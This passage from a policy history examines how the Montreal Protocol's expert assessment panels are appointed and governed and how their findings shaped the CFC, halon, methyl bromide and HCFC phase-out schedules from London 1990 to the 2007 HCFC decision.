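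### Parson's three conditions

From this history Parson derives three conditions for a successful technology assessment.

- **A hard but focused problem.** A single company must find it too difficult or unrewarding to solve alone, but it must be narrow enough for organisers to know which experts to invite.
- **Shared expertise and opposing interests.** Members must know enough about one another's subjects to recognise a weak claim, and have enough at stake on different sides to challenge it.
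- **A moderate private stake.** Companies must gain enough to take part seriously, but not so much that they spend the meetings competing for advantage.

The conditions can conflict. A group with a wider range of specialists can solve more problems, but fewer of its members will be able to check any particular claim.

Parson supports the last condition with the panel's own failures, though he does not name them. When companies believed they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously, and the resulting reports were technically weak and easier to challenge. When a judgement might make or ruin particular firms, members held back information. Methyl bromide may be an example of the first kind of failure, since Canan and colleagues treat it as an exception to the general success and note that powerful governments backed its agricultural users.

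Parson compares the panel with the IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Its authors came mainly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups, and hardly anyone from private companies took part. They wrote chapters on broad issues and had to document their response to every review comment, and the summary went through the IPCC's usual line-by-line approval. As of 2002, Parson found the results broad, uneven and of little practical use, although the IPCC's work on atmospheric science, under the same procedure, was widely respected.

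This is reasonable evidence that a procedure can suit science and still fail for technology, but weaker evidence that the ozone panel's procedure would have worked for climate change, because the incentives were different too. Emitting carbon dioxide cost nothing in most of the industrialised world in 2002, so a steel company had far less reason to send its best engineer to a climate panel than an electronics company had to send one to the solvents group. The comparison between 1979 and 1989 has the same weakness, since the new procedure and the first binding cuts arrived within two years of each other. Parson credits the cuts with first bringing the companies in, so the binding limits may have mattered more than the panel's design.

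Parson sees the problem and suggests starting small. Even a carbon price of a few dollars a tonne would get some firms' attention, and a credible threat of regulation might be enough. He would also divide the subject into parts, such as steelmaking, household appliances and the fuel efficiency of cars. He leaves out gas turbines and solar cells because a more efficient design can give a company a decisive lead in those fields, so companies would have too much reason to keep their best ideas to themselves.

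That exclusion considerably limits what the model can do. An industry where a small technical lead is very valuable fails the last condition, however good the panel's procedures are.

### Who appoints the experts

In 1988, the organisers chose their members with little political oversight, but governments have since taken more control. The current terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, date from 2012 and replaced an earlier set.

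Under these terms the panel has about 18 to 22 members, including the co-chairs of its committees. Governments nominate them, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half should come from Article 5 Parties, and nobody may serve while representing a government under the Protocol. Each committee has about 20 members. Its co-chairs appoint them after consulting the panel, and every nomination requires full consultation with the expert's own government.

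The Parties choose the panel, but the panel largely decides who does the detailed technical work. Once appointed, members may not take instructions from their governments or employers. The panel must forward each committee's report without changing its substance, though it may attach comments. This prevents the senior members from quietly changing a date that a committee has agreed on.

A 2019 decision made nominations somewhat more transparent. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* explains that governments now submit a standard form for each nominee to the panel, and other Parties can read the form before they decide. The panel also publishes a list of the expertise it lacks, which makes it harder for governments to justify nominating someone it does not need.

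### Disclosure and recusal

The 2012 rules define a conflict of interest as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. This includes the interests of a partner or dependant, but not strong opinions, since members are expected to have different views and affiliations. Members should disclose a job with an affected company, but it does not automatically disqualify them. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the people the panel was designed to attract.

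Members must declare their interests every year and report any important change within 30 days. They may withhold commercial secrets and a few other kinds of information, but they must say that they are doing so and take no part in discussions or decisions on the subject. For example, an engineer who keeps an employer's process secret cannot help to judge competing processes.

A member with a conflict of interest may have to give up their vote on the matter or leave the discussion. Either way, colleagues can still ask the member questions, so the panel keeps the expertise. If a case about a member of the main panel is disputed, the other members decide it, and recusal requires a three-quarters majority. On a panel of 20, 15 of the other 19 members would have to agree, so five could block a recusal. Government representatives can advise on a dispute but cannot order a recusal.

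The published declarations are short and fairly plain. Takeshi Eriguchi, a co-chair of the medical and chemicals committee, signed one in December 2024 that appears on the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page. In it he states that he is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs, HFCs and some of their replacements, and that AGC pays for his participation. He declares no patents or shares in the field. Adam Chattaway, a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, works for Collins Aerospace, which makes fire suppression systems for aircraft and usually pays his costs. The declarations show what interests each employer might have, but give no amounts of money.

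Like company employees, several independent consultants on the panel have interests to declare. They list work for the UN agencies that carry out projects under the Protocol, which the rules specifically require members to disclose. The panel also estimates how much money the Protocol's fund for developing countries needs, and in July 2026 it put the figure for 2027–2029 at between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the United States called the scenarios "maximalist", while China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified. The Parties asked for a supplementary report and later agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The objections were to the panel's assumptions, not its members, but they suggest that governments give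 its judgement less weight when deciding how much some of them should pay others.

### What the rules can and cannot do

The written rules on disclosure, recusal, fixed terms and the duty to report minority views deal mainly with hidden interests and with members who abuse their position. Protection against known interests comes mostly from the mix of members. Everyone on Eriguchi's committee can know who employs him, and if he overstated the case for an AGC product, the person most likely to stop him would be a colleague who used it or sold an alternative. The 2012 terms call for a balance of expertise and, as far as possible, of perspectives, but they cannot guarantee that suitable people will volunteer. Parson, writing ten years earlier, thought ground rules and professional norms gave some protection, but that the panel had also needed the stronger control provided by members' divergent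 interests.

The mix gives less protection when most of the affected companies want the same thing. At the July 2026 meeting, the panel warned that broad PFAS rules could reduce the supply of both controlled chemicals and their substitutes. It called on countries to regulate PFAS more consistently and to consider the differences between individual chemicals. Chemical manufacturers and the equipment makers who buy from them could both benefit. The panel may well be right, and it has academic and government members who could object. But its terms forbid it to recommend policy, and a call for more consistent regulation comes close to doing so. When the EU questioned it, the panel replied that it was always "policy neutral".

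The Parties have been discussing how to reorganise the panel. In November 2025 they postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), although ECOLEX's *Decision XXXVII/18* (2025) records that they changed the panel's membership at the same meeting. In July 2026 the panel repeated a proposal to split the medical and chemicals committee into two formal subcommittees. The committee already works in two halves and has 40 members, twice the usual number. The United States asked how the panel consulted the committees on whether to restructure them, and the panel admitted that the committees' answers might be biased.

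Funding may affect the panel's independence more than the new structure does. The panel and its committees depend on more than 150 volunteers, and the panel has reported difficulty paying for in-person meetings. The Secretariat expects the Protocol's trust fund to fall below its required reserve by 2031 if nothing changes. That fund pays for many of the academics and independent consultants to travel, whereas Eriguchi and Chattaway can rely on their employers. If the travel money ran short, some of the people best placed to challenge the company experts could not attend.

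## Turning findings into earlier dates: London 1990 and Copenhagen 1992

The panels could report that a cut was necessary and feasible for industry, but only governments could write a date into the treaty. They first did so in London in June 1990. The new limits became binding on every Party less than two and a half years after the panels were formed.

### The timetable for London

UNEP set up the panels in October 1988. In May 1989 the First Meeting of the Parties, in Helsinki, created a working group open to every Party and asked it to merge the panels' four reports into one and draft changes to the treaty. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's Executive Director, summarised the draft findings in his *Note by the Executive Director* (1989), dated 17 July. The group met in Nairobi from 28 August to 5 September, although the complete reports were not due until November.

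Governments therefore began drafting from summaries. Their proposals had to reach the Parties by December 1989, six months before the London meeting, and the Secretariat needed time to translate them.

In November the group's legal drafters concluded that the Parties could consider proposals made after the December deadline, as long as these were sufficiently related to proposals already in circulation. UNEP's *Report Of The Sixth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* quotes this reading, which governments endorsed again before the Copenhagen meeting. Once someone had proposed ending CFCs in 2000, another government could presumably still ask for 1997. This allowed negotiators to keep arguing about dates long after the experts had finished.

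The Parties adopted the adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991.

The panels' findings did not start the push for tighter limits. Finland's environment minister, who had presided at Helsinki, told the London meeting that governments had reached political agreement there to strengthen the Protocol, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). That was two months before Tolba's note, but the panels had already been at work for seven months, so officials may well have known what they would find. Still, the assessments probably influenced how far and how fast to tighten the limits more than whether to tighten them.

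### What the panels advised in 1989

Tolba's note reported that scientists had confirmed that CFCs were a major cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, in which about half of the ozone disappears each spring. They had found the same disturbed chemistry over the Arctic, but no comparable ozone loss. After correcting errors in older measurements, they found that winter ozone over northern latitudes had fallen by 2 to 6 per cent between 1969 and 1986, which natural processes could not explain. The effects panel calculated that each 1 per cent loss of ozone might cause 3 per cent more non-melanoma skin cancer.

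The note set out five options as illustrations:

- Keep the 1987 limits.
- End the chemicals already under control by 2000, or as close to that date as possible.
- End CFCs and halons, and freeze methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that is also a raw material for other chemicals.
- End CFCs, halons, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride.
- End all of these, and restrict HCFCs and HFCs so that the substitutes had an average ozone-depleting potential of no more than 0.02.

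Under the 1987 limits, the ozone hole might never close. Tolba believed that only the strictest option would allow the atmosphere to recover, and even then it could take centuries. He estimated that each year's delay in making the cuts would add perhaps a decade.

The technology experts saw no technical obstacle to the first three options. They judged that users could cut CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000 but would need until about 2005 to stop using them completely. Halon emissions could fall by 50 to 60 per cent by 1997. Ending them altogether was feasible but would probably increase fire damage. Substitutes existed for almost every use of methyl chloroform. HCFCs and HFCs would probably be essential as replacements for CFCs until 2000, so the strictest option depended on controlling HCFC emissions after that.

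The economic panel, which was still separate, did not think cost ruled out any of the options. Its one condition was that governments create an effective way to pay for substitutes and technology in developing countries that could not afford them. Tolba added that a very fast phase-out would cost much more, because firms would have to abandon equipment early and might adopt hastily developed alternatives that used more energy.

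His own recommendations followed the technology experts closely. He proposed cutting methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, as well as CFCs and halons, by 95 per cent by 2000 and phasing them all out by 2005. He also wanted to bar any substitute with an ozone-depleting potential above 0.02.

### What London adopted

The Parties agreed to halve CFC consumption in 1995, cut it by 85 per cent in 1997 and end it in 2000, five years before the date in Tolba's note. Halon consumption would be halved in 1995 and end in 2000, though the Parties could exempt essential uses. The London Amendment added ten more CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, all to end in 2000, with carbon tetrachloride cut by 85 per cent in 1995. Methyl chloroform would be cut by 30 per cent in 1995 and 70 per cent in 2000, and end in 2005.

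At the London meeting, Tolba asked governments to commit to phasing out substitutes, including HCFCs, within a specified period, but the amendment only required them to report data on HCFCs.

Many developed countries wanted to go further on CFCs. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament, the European Community went into the meeting wanting to halve CFCs by 1991–92 and end them by 1997, or at least before 2000. When the Parties settled on 2000, thirteen countries, including Australia, Canada, West Germany and Sweden, signed a separate declaration promising to stop by 1997. The European Commission associated itself with the declaration and said it had accepted the agreed schedule reluctantly.

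The governments that held out for 2000 are harder to identify, because UNEP's report of the meeting names no government that opposed 1997. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union attended and did not sign the declaration, but Britain did not sign either, even though it also supported 1997, with an exemption for medical aerosols. Chris Patten, the British environment secretary, suspected that nobody had asked him to sign because he was chairing the conference, according to Hansard (1990).

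The European Community was not the most ambitious on every chemical. It had proposed to cut methyl chloroform by only 50 per cent by 2000 and to consider faster cuts in 1994. In London, the parties agreed to cut it by 70 per cent by 2000 and phase it out completely by 2005.

David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental campaign group, complained that governments were focusing on the symbolism of the end date and neglecting early cuts (Los Angeles Times, *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*, 1990).

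The arithmetic supports him. Under the London terms, each developed country could still consume 15 per cent of its 1986 amount a year from 1997 to 1999. Ending CFCs at the start of 1997 would therefore have avoided at most 45 per cent of one year's consumption at the 1986 rate (3 × 15). Halving consumption from 1992 instead of 1995, roughly as the Community had proposed, would have avoided 150 per cent (3 × 50), more than three times as much.

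The London meeting even removed one early cut, the 20 per cent reduction due in July 1993. The new schedule in UNEP's report of the meeting required no reduction below the 1986 level until January 1995, so the new limits were looser than the old ones for eighteen months.

This mattered less than it might have, because firms were cutting CFCs faster than the treaty required. By early 1992 world CFC consumption was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level, so a requirement to reach half the 1986 level that year would have meant cutting only another ten percentage points. The early limits would have made the most difference in countries that lagged behind the average.

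The countries that wanted a 1997 phase-out won another chance to seek an earlier date. The adjustment required the Parties to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. Article 6 only obliges the Parties to reconsider the limits, without specifying whether to tighten them.

### The Multilateral Fund

Earlier dates for developed countries also meant a heavier burden for Article 5 Parties, the developing countries that followed the same steps ten years later. They would now have to stop consuming CFCs in 2010 instead of halving their consumption by 2008, and without help they would have to pay for new factories, equipment and licences.

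China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, had not joined the treaty. At a conference in London in 1989, they warned that they would not sign unless developed countries paid much of the cost. Their absence threatened the treaty because their industries could expand CFC production while other countries cut back. Meeting the economic panel's condition therefore also mattered for persuading the two countries to join.

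The United States nearly prevented the deal. In May 1990, at a preparatory meeting in Geneva, it announced that it would oppose any requirement for additional aid, arguing that the World Bank had enough money. The Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990) attributes this position to John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, and Richard Darman, the budget director. Developing countries and America's closest allies protested. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was among those who urged President Bush to change course. In mid-June, days before the final talks opened, Sununu announced that the United States would support additional funds.

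The sums were fairly modest. China estimated that compliance would cost it about $40 million over the first three years, close to Tolba's own figure. The Parties created a Multilateral Fund of up to $240 million for three years, a quarter of it from the United States. The Los Angeles Times had reported that developing countries wanted more say in how the Fund spent its money. In London, the Parties gave developed and developing countries seven seats each on the Fund's executive committee, and any vote on the Fund needed a majority of both groups.

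The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the Protocol. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its machinery to stop using CFC-12, the Fund can pay for the conversion, but it should take account of any savings that result. Contributions follow the United Nations scale of assessments. Some delegations had wanted to base them on each country's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, which would have charged the heaviest users the most.

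The amendment also states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on effective financial cooperation and transfer of technology. A developing country that cannot meet a limit because this help has fallen short may notify the Secretariat. No one may then use the non-compliance procedure against it until the Parties have met to decide what to do. This gave developing countries some protection if donors set strict dates and then failed to pay.

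Technology remained the harder issue. Private companies owned most of it, so governments could not promise to hand it over. The Parties agreed to take "every practicable step" to transfer it on fair and favourable terms, which was enough for the Indian and Chinese delegations to say they would recommend joining.

By the spring of 1992, 15 of the 36 countries that had pledged money to the Fund for 1991 had not paid in full, and the Fund had received about $37 million. Tolba called its finances disappointing, just as he was asking developing countries to consider shortening their ten-year delay.

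### New findings and the Copenhagen dates

The second round of assessments came out in late 1991, two years after the first. Tolba had suggested in his 1989 note that the Parties might convene the panels every two years while knowledge was advancing quickly. In the spring of 1992, he told the working group that ending CFCs in 2000 now seemed far too slow.

The most important scientific finding was that the middle latitudes, where most people in the developed countries live, were losing ozone in both hemispheres, and in spring and summer as well as winter. In 1989 scientists had reported only winter losses in the northern hemisphere. People spend more time outdoors in summer and the sun is stronger, so a summer loss is likely to expose them to more ultraviolet radiation than a winter loss of the same size. Chlorine and bromine from human activity were the most likely cause of the losses.

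Robert Watson, who presented the combined findings of the panels, gave the negotiators three aims:

- Keep the peak of chlorine and bromine as low as possible.
- Return chlorine to 3 parts per billion as soon as possible. This was its level in the mid-1980s, around when scientists first observed the spring and summer losses.
- Return it to 2 parts per billion, the level of about 1975, when the Antarctic hole began.

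Watson explained that the quickest way to lower the chlorine peak was to cut short-lived gases such as methyl chloroform, because the amount in the air falls soon after emissions do. CFCs stay in the air much longer, so they matter more for returning chlorine to 2 parts per billion.

Stephen Andersen presented the technology panel's judgement that developed countries could phase out the controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997, apart from a few essential uses. They could almost eliminate CFCs by 1996 if they recycled aggressively and converted existing equipment. Halons could end by 1996 or earlier, because industry had already made enough to meet essential needs for decades if users pooled and shared the stock. Methyl chloroform would take until sometime between 1995 and 2000, and small firms would need extra help. The whole schedule depended on using HCFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning,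 insulating foam and other applications.

In November 1992 the Parties moved the CFC phase-out forward from 2000 to 1996, with a 75 per cent cut in 1994, and the halon phase-out from 2000 to 1994. They also set phase-out dates of 1996 for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform and 2030 for HCFCs, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*. The Parties also made the Multilateral Fund permanent.

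At Copenhagen the parties tightened the early limits as well as the final date. From 1994 to 1999, the London limits would have let a developed country consume a total of 245 per cent of its 1986 level (100 + 50 + 50 + 15 + 15 + 15). The Copenhagen limits allowed 50 per cent, all of it in 1994 and 1995. They also closed most of the eighteen-month gap that London had opened.

The phase-out date for methyl chloroform moved nine years earlier, a bigger change than for any other chemical, which fits Watson's advice about the peak. His reasoning held up. By 1998 chlorine in the lower atmosphere was falling, largely because methyl chloroform had declined, while chlorine from CFCs was still rising slightly.

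### Methyl bromide and the ten-year delay

Some findings in the 1991 assessments pointed to a difficult agreement. The scientific panel identified methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, as a serious threat and gave it an ozone-depleting potential of 0.6. Watson calculated that each 10 per cent reduction in atmospheric methyl bromide would help about as much as ending CFCs or halons three years earlier.

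However, the sea and other natural sources also release methyl bromide, and nobody knew how much came from people. Reducing the amount in the air by 10 per cent would require people to cut their emissions by about 20 per cent if they produce half of it, or by 40 per cent if they produce only a quarter. Many delegations, particularly concerned about farming in developing countries, said there were no viable alternatives and asked for more study before any controls. Others considered regulation urgent.

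The working group asked for an interim assessment of 30 to 40 pages within a few months, in time for its next meeting, and a fuller one within two years. At Copenhagen the Parties added methyl bromide to the treaty but agreed only on a future freeze for developed countries, with exceptions. They had an estimate of the harm but no feasible date for ending the chemical's use, and they adopted a much weaker limit than they had for CFCs.

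Developing countries used the assessments to resist a different proposal. Tolba wanted to shorten their ten-year delay in applying the controls, and a member of the technology panel said faster action was feasible with enough money from the Fund. Watson had modelled a five-year delay and found that atmospheric chlorine would fall only slightly sooner. Several delegations concluded that the benefit was insignificant and the cost high. A panel that calculates the benefit of each option will sometimes give governments a good reason to reject one.

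UNEP's record of these talks reveals little about individual countries' positions. Eight countries or regional groups submitted written proposals, and many delegations welcomed faster dates. One delegation objected that the London Amendment was not yet in force and asked for serious consultations before any further change. *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*, the India Environment Portal's press account of the Copenhagen meeting, credits reports of faster ozone loss with spurring the Parties to act.

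### Advice and decisions compared

For each round, the table compares what the technology experts thought feasible with what the Parties then adopted for developed countries. For methyl bromide, it gives the scientific finding instead, because there was no feasible date to report.

| Chemical | 1989 advice | London 1990 | 1991 advice | Copenhagen 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | Cut 95–98% by 2000; end about 2005 | End in 2000 | Almost end by 1996 | End in 1996 |
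| Halons | Cut emissions 50–60% by 1997; ending them raises fire risk | End in 2000, except essential uses | End by 1996 or earlier | End in 1994, except essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Almost end emissions; no date | End in 2000 | End in 1995–1997 | End in 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | Almost end emissions; no date | End in 2005 | End in 1995–2000 | End in 1996 |
| HCFCs | Probably essential until 2000 | Report data only | Still needed for several uses | Gradual cuts; end by 2030 |
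| Methyl bromide | None | No limit | Potential of 0.6; human share uncertain | Future freeze, with exceptions |

The Parties never chose a later date for CFCs or halons than the expert panel considered feasible, and in London they chose a date for CFCs five years earlier than the panel advised. By 1992 the panel had moved its estimate for CFCs about nine years earlier, and the Parties adopted the new date almost exactly.

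That shift may mean the 1989 estimate was too cautious, in which case governments were right to overrule it. Or the London deadline may have made the faster phase-out possible, since firms that knew they had to stop by 2000 had a strong reason to find substitutes. Both are probably true to some extent. Either way, governments treated the panel's date as a starting point for negotiation. If they had treated 2005 as the earliest date they could responsibly choose, the London agreement would have been weaker.

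For halons the comparison is less exact, because the 1989 advice concerned emissions and the treaty limits production.

### Effects on chlorine and skin cancer

After chairing the London conference, Patten told Parliament that chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from 3.5 parts per billion to about 5.9 by 2040 under the 1987 limits. With the London limits, he said, it would peak in 1997, just above the 1990 level, and fall to about 3 by 2040.

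The panels later described London's effect more cautiously. Their 1999 synthesis for UNEP used equivalent chlorine, which includes bromine. By that measure, London greatly slowed projected growth between 2000 and 2040 but still allowed rapid growth to return afterwards. Copenhagen was the first round projected to bring a peak, though growth could still return much later.

These accounts differ on whether London was enough to produce a peak. This may be partly because Patten's figures covered only chlorine, whereas London did not limit methyl bromide. HCFCs were also uncontrolled, and the two projections may have been based on different growth in HCFC use. The panels' account is probably the better guide, because the panels compared all the rounds on the same measure and had several more years of data. The combined amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the lower atmosphere actually peaked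 in about 1994.

In *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements*, a paper published in *Nature* in 1996, Slaper and colleagues examined how such differences would affect skin cancer rates. They modelled ozone loss under three scenarios and estimated the extra skin cancer that would follow. The estimates cover fair-skinned people in the United States and north-west Europe, and Our World in Data sets out the assumptions in *Excess skin cancer cases per million (Montreal Protocol)*.

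- **No limits.** Emissions grow by 3 per cent a year, and the incidence of skin cancer up to quadruples by 2100.
- **The 1987 Protocol.** Five important chemicals fall by half by the end of 1999, and incidence up to doubles by 2100 and is still rising.
- **Copenhagen.** Production of 21 chemicals ends by the close of 1995. Incidence peaks at almost 10 per cent above normal around 2060, some 60 years after the low point in ozone.

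By 2100 the original treaty avoids more cancer than the later tightening does, reducing the increase from as much as 300 per cent to as much as 100 per cent. But it only slows the rise, which the Copenhagen limits eventually reverse. Slaper and colleagues did not model London separately, so we can't tell from their results how much of the later improvement is due to London and how much to Copenhagen.

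The estimate without limits is the least certain. It is probably too high, because growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies emissions about nineteen times in a century, and some governments and firms would surely have acted before then. The estimate for the Copenhagen scenario may be too low if it assumes that production ended everywhere in 1995, because the treaty gave developing countries longer. Watson found that a shorter delay would lower chlorine only slightly, which suggests that this error is fairly small.

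## Repeating the process for new chemicals: Vienna 1995 to Kigali 2016

In Copenhagen, the Parties set an end date for developed countries' use of every major chemical except methyl bromide. Developing countries still had no limits on methyl bromide or HCFCs. The Parties also had not settled whether the ten-year delay for the older chemicals ran from the London dates or from the earlier dates set in Copenhagen. They dealt with these issues in Vienna in 1995, Montreal in 1997 and Beijing in 1999.

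### Methyl bromide and the developing countries' dates

The panels reported in 1994 that ozone-depleting gases were building up more slowly in the lower atmosphere, according to their 1999 synthesis for UNEP. But Antarctic ozone losses continued unabated, and developing countries were making and using considerably more halon. The technology panel also identified alternatives to methyl bromide, except for quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which keep pests from travelling with traded goods.

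Negotiators did not have that last finding in 1992. In Vienna they agreed that developed countries would cut methyl bromide by 25 per cent in 2001 and 50 per cent in 2005, then stop in 2010 apart from critical agricultural uses. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* gives the text, along with the changes made in Montreal and Beijing. In Montreal, less than two years after Vienna, the Parties moved the end date to 2005 and set cuts of 25 per cent in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001 and 70 per cent in 2003. Under the Vienna schedule, a developed country could have used a total of 750 per cent of its 1991 amount from 1999 to 2009. The Montreal schedule allowed 310 per cent, plus any exemptions.

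Both decisions cite the Article 6 assessments as their basis, yet the panels did not complete a full round of assessments between the two decisions. The technology panel did publish annual updates, so governments had newer information about substitutes. The change is hard to attribute to new atmospheric science, though, because the scientific panel's next report made methyl bromide look less harmful.

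In Vienna the Parties also lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, the scientific panel's figure. This had no effect on the limits. Methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, and each country's limit is a percentage of its own past use, so the potential cancels out of the calculation. Perhaps for that reason, the Parties kept 0.6 in Beijing even though the panel had since reduced its estimate to 0.4.

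The Parties set developing countries' dates for CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform ten years after those in the 1990 London schedule. Developed countries were by then following the faster Copenhagen schedule, so the gap between the two groups was longer than ten years. The table uses the end dates in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

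| Chemical | Developed countries | Article 5 Parties | Delay in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 | 14 |
| Halons | 1994 | 2010 | 16 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1996 | 2010 | 14 |
| Methyl chloroform | 1996 | 2015 | 19 |
| Methyl bromide | 2005 | 2015 | 10 |
| HCFCs | 2030 | 2040 | 10 |

In Vienna, the Parties agreed to freeze developing countries' HCFC consumption in 2016 at whatever level it reached in 2015. They also slightly lowered the cap on developed countries' HCFC consumption.

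In Beijing the Parties addressed a gap in the production limits. Factories in developed countries could still make CFCs and halons for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, years after their own governments had ended domestic use. In 1998 the foams committee had reported that CFC-11 was still widely available in developing countries and generally cheaper than the alternatives, which slowed the switch to them. The Parties decided to reduce this CFC production in steps from 2003 and end it in 2010.

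They also added bromochloromethane to the treaty and phased it out in 2002, with no delay for developing countries. The synthesis projected that equivalent chlorine would not start rising again after Vienna if everyone complied, so the changes made in Beijing mostly closed gaps.

The panels reported again in 2002. For the first time, a full round of assessments led to no tighter limits, and the next change came in 2007.

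### HCFCs and the special report of 2005

Developing countries could increase their HCFC use without limit until 2015, and their use was growing quickly. IISD links the growth partly to the Clean Development Mechanism, which rewarded emission cuts in developing countries with tradable credits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Factories that make HCFC-22, a common coolant, also produce HFC-23 as a waste gas. Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 counted as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory could profit by making more HCFC-22 and destroying the extra HFC-23.

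The two treaties already overlapped in other ways, because most ozone-depleting chemicals are greenhouse gases, as are the HFCs that often replace them. In 2002 the governing bodies of both treaties asked for a joint report on the substitutes. The IPCC and the technology panel delivered it in 2005, outside the four-year schedule.

The IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005) compares the gases by global warming potential, here the warming a kilogram of a gas causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The potential is 10,720 for CFC-12, 1,780 for HCFC-22 and 1,410 for HFC-134a. A refrigerator maker who replaced CFC-12 with the same weight of HFC-134a would therefore reduce the warming from leaks by 87 per cent. Combined emissions of CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs fell from about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year around 1990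 to about 2.5 billion around 2000, largely because of such replacements and because less gas was emitted in total.

The experts also estimated that old equipment, foams and stockpiles held another 21 billion tonnes in 2002, and neither treaty required anyone to stop it leaking. They expected HFCs to cause only about 1 per cent of the warming effect of all long-lived greenhouse gases in 2015. The report used older scenarios for later decades without reassessing them, so governments still lacked a reliable estimate of future HFC use.

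### The climate case for an earlier HCFC phase-out

When A. R. Ravishankara presented the scheduled 2006 scientific assessment to the Parties, he said that global ozone had stopped declining and the Protocol was "working as intended", although the date of recovery remained uncertain. The panels had calculated in 1998 that even ending all HCFC emissions in 2004 would avoid only 5 per cent of future ozone loss. On ozone grounds alone, the case for asking developing countries to give up HCFCs sooner was fairly modest.

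*The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007), a paper from outside the formal process, supplied a stronger argument. It compared actual emissions with those in a world without the Protocol, where emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals grow by 2 to 3 per cent a year from 1987. The paper then subtracted two side effects from the difference. Ozone loss cools the climate, which offsets about a fifth of the warming from the chemicals, and the Protocol had increased the use of HFCs.

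| Step, for the year 2010 | Billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
| --- | --- |
| Extra emissions without the Protocol | 13.3 to 16.7 |
| Less the cooling from greater ozone loss | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Less the HFCs used as substitutes | 0.9 |
| Net emissions avoided | 9.7 to 12.5 |

They compared this with the Kyoto Protocol's first target, which they estimated at about 2 billion tonnes a year. Half of that is the promised cut below 1990 levels, and half is the growth in emissions that participating countries would otherwise have had. By that measure, the ozone treaty had done about five or six times as much for the climate as Kyoto was meant to do.

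The comparison is weakest in its assumptions about what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Velders and colleagues acknowledge that governments would almost certainly have brought these gases into the Kyoto Protocol if Montreal had not covered them, so some of the cuts would have happened later anyway. But Montreal's estimated cuts exceed Kyoto's by enough that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were considerably lower.

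An earlier HCFC phase-out might not help the climate, despite the Protocol's impressive record. Users were replacing HCFC-22 with HFC blends that had higher warming potentials, and the authors warned that a faster phase-out might increase this switching. They found that further measures could save 1.2 billion tonnes a year by 2015, mainly by preventing leaks and destroying old stocks, which an earlier end date would not necessarily achieve.

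Two of the authors, Fahey and Daniel (2008), later estimated in *Climate Benefits of the Montreal Protocol* that the phase-out itself could save 12 to 15 billion tonnes in total, depending on the substitutes. They also credit the earlier paper with helping to bring about the 2007 agreement, noting that nine Parties had formally proposed changes to the HCFC limits and that several cited the study. In *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) go further and call it "the motivation" for the decision.

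Stephen Andersen co-wrote both papers, so the authors are assessing their own influence. The citations are better evidence. The American delegation also argued in Montreal that a faster phase-out would do more for the climate than the Kyoto measures. But governments had other reasons to act, including the rapid growth in production, and commercial interests may have mattered too.

The paper was only partly independent of the assessment panels. The idea for it arose in June 2006 at Les Diablerets, Switzerland, where the scientific panel held its plenary review of that year's assessment. Andersen was a co-chair of the technology panel. David Fahey and John Daniel worked at NOAA, which helps produce the scientific assessments, and a fifth author worked for the chemical company DuPont. The team used the panels' data and contacts but did not have to wait for a request from governments or for the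 next report in 2010.

### The 2007 schedules

The Parties also had advice from the technology panel. They had asked it in 2006 for a special report on further measures, with a focus on HCFCs, and Andersen told them in Montreal that the panel recommended an accelerated phase-out. China objected that alternative technologies were lacking and that a faster phase-out would harm its economy. Japan wanted any faster schedule to take account of the money available. Brazil and Argentina, which had jointly proposed a faster schedule, said that their proposal depended on sufficient funding.

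UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* sets out the bargain. The percentages in the table are cuts in consumption from each group's baseline.

| Year | Developed, old | Developed, new | Article 5, old | Article 5, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 65% | 75% | No limit | No limit |
| 2013 | 65% | 75% | No limit | Freeze at 2009–10 average |
| 2015 | 90% | 90% | No limit | 10% |
| 2016 | 90% | 90% | Freeze at 2015 level | 10% |
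| 2020 | 99.5% | 99.5% | Freeze | 35% |
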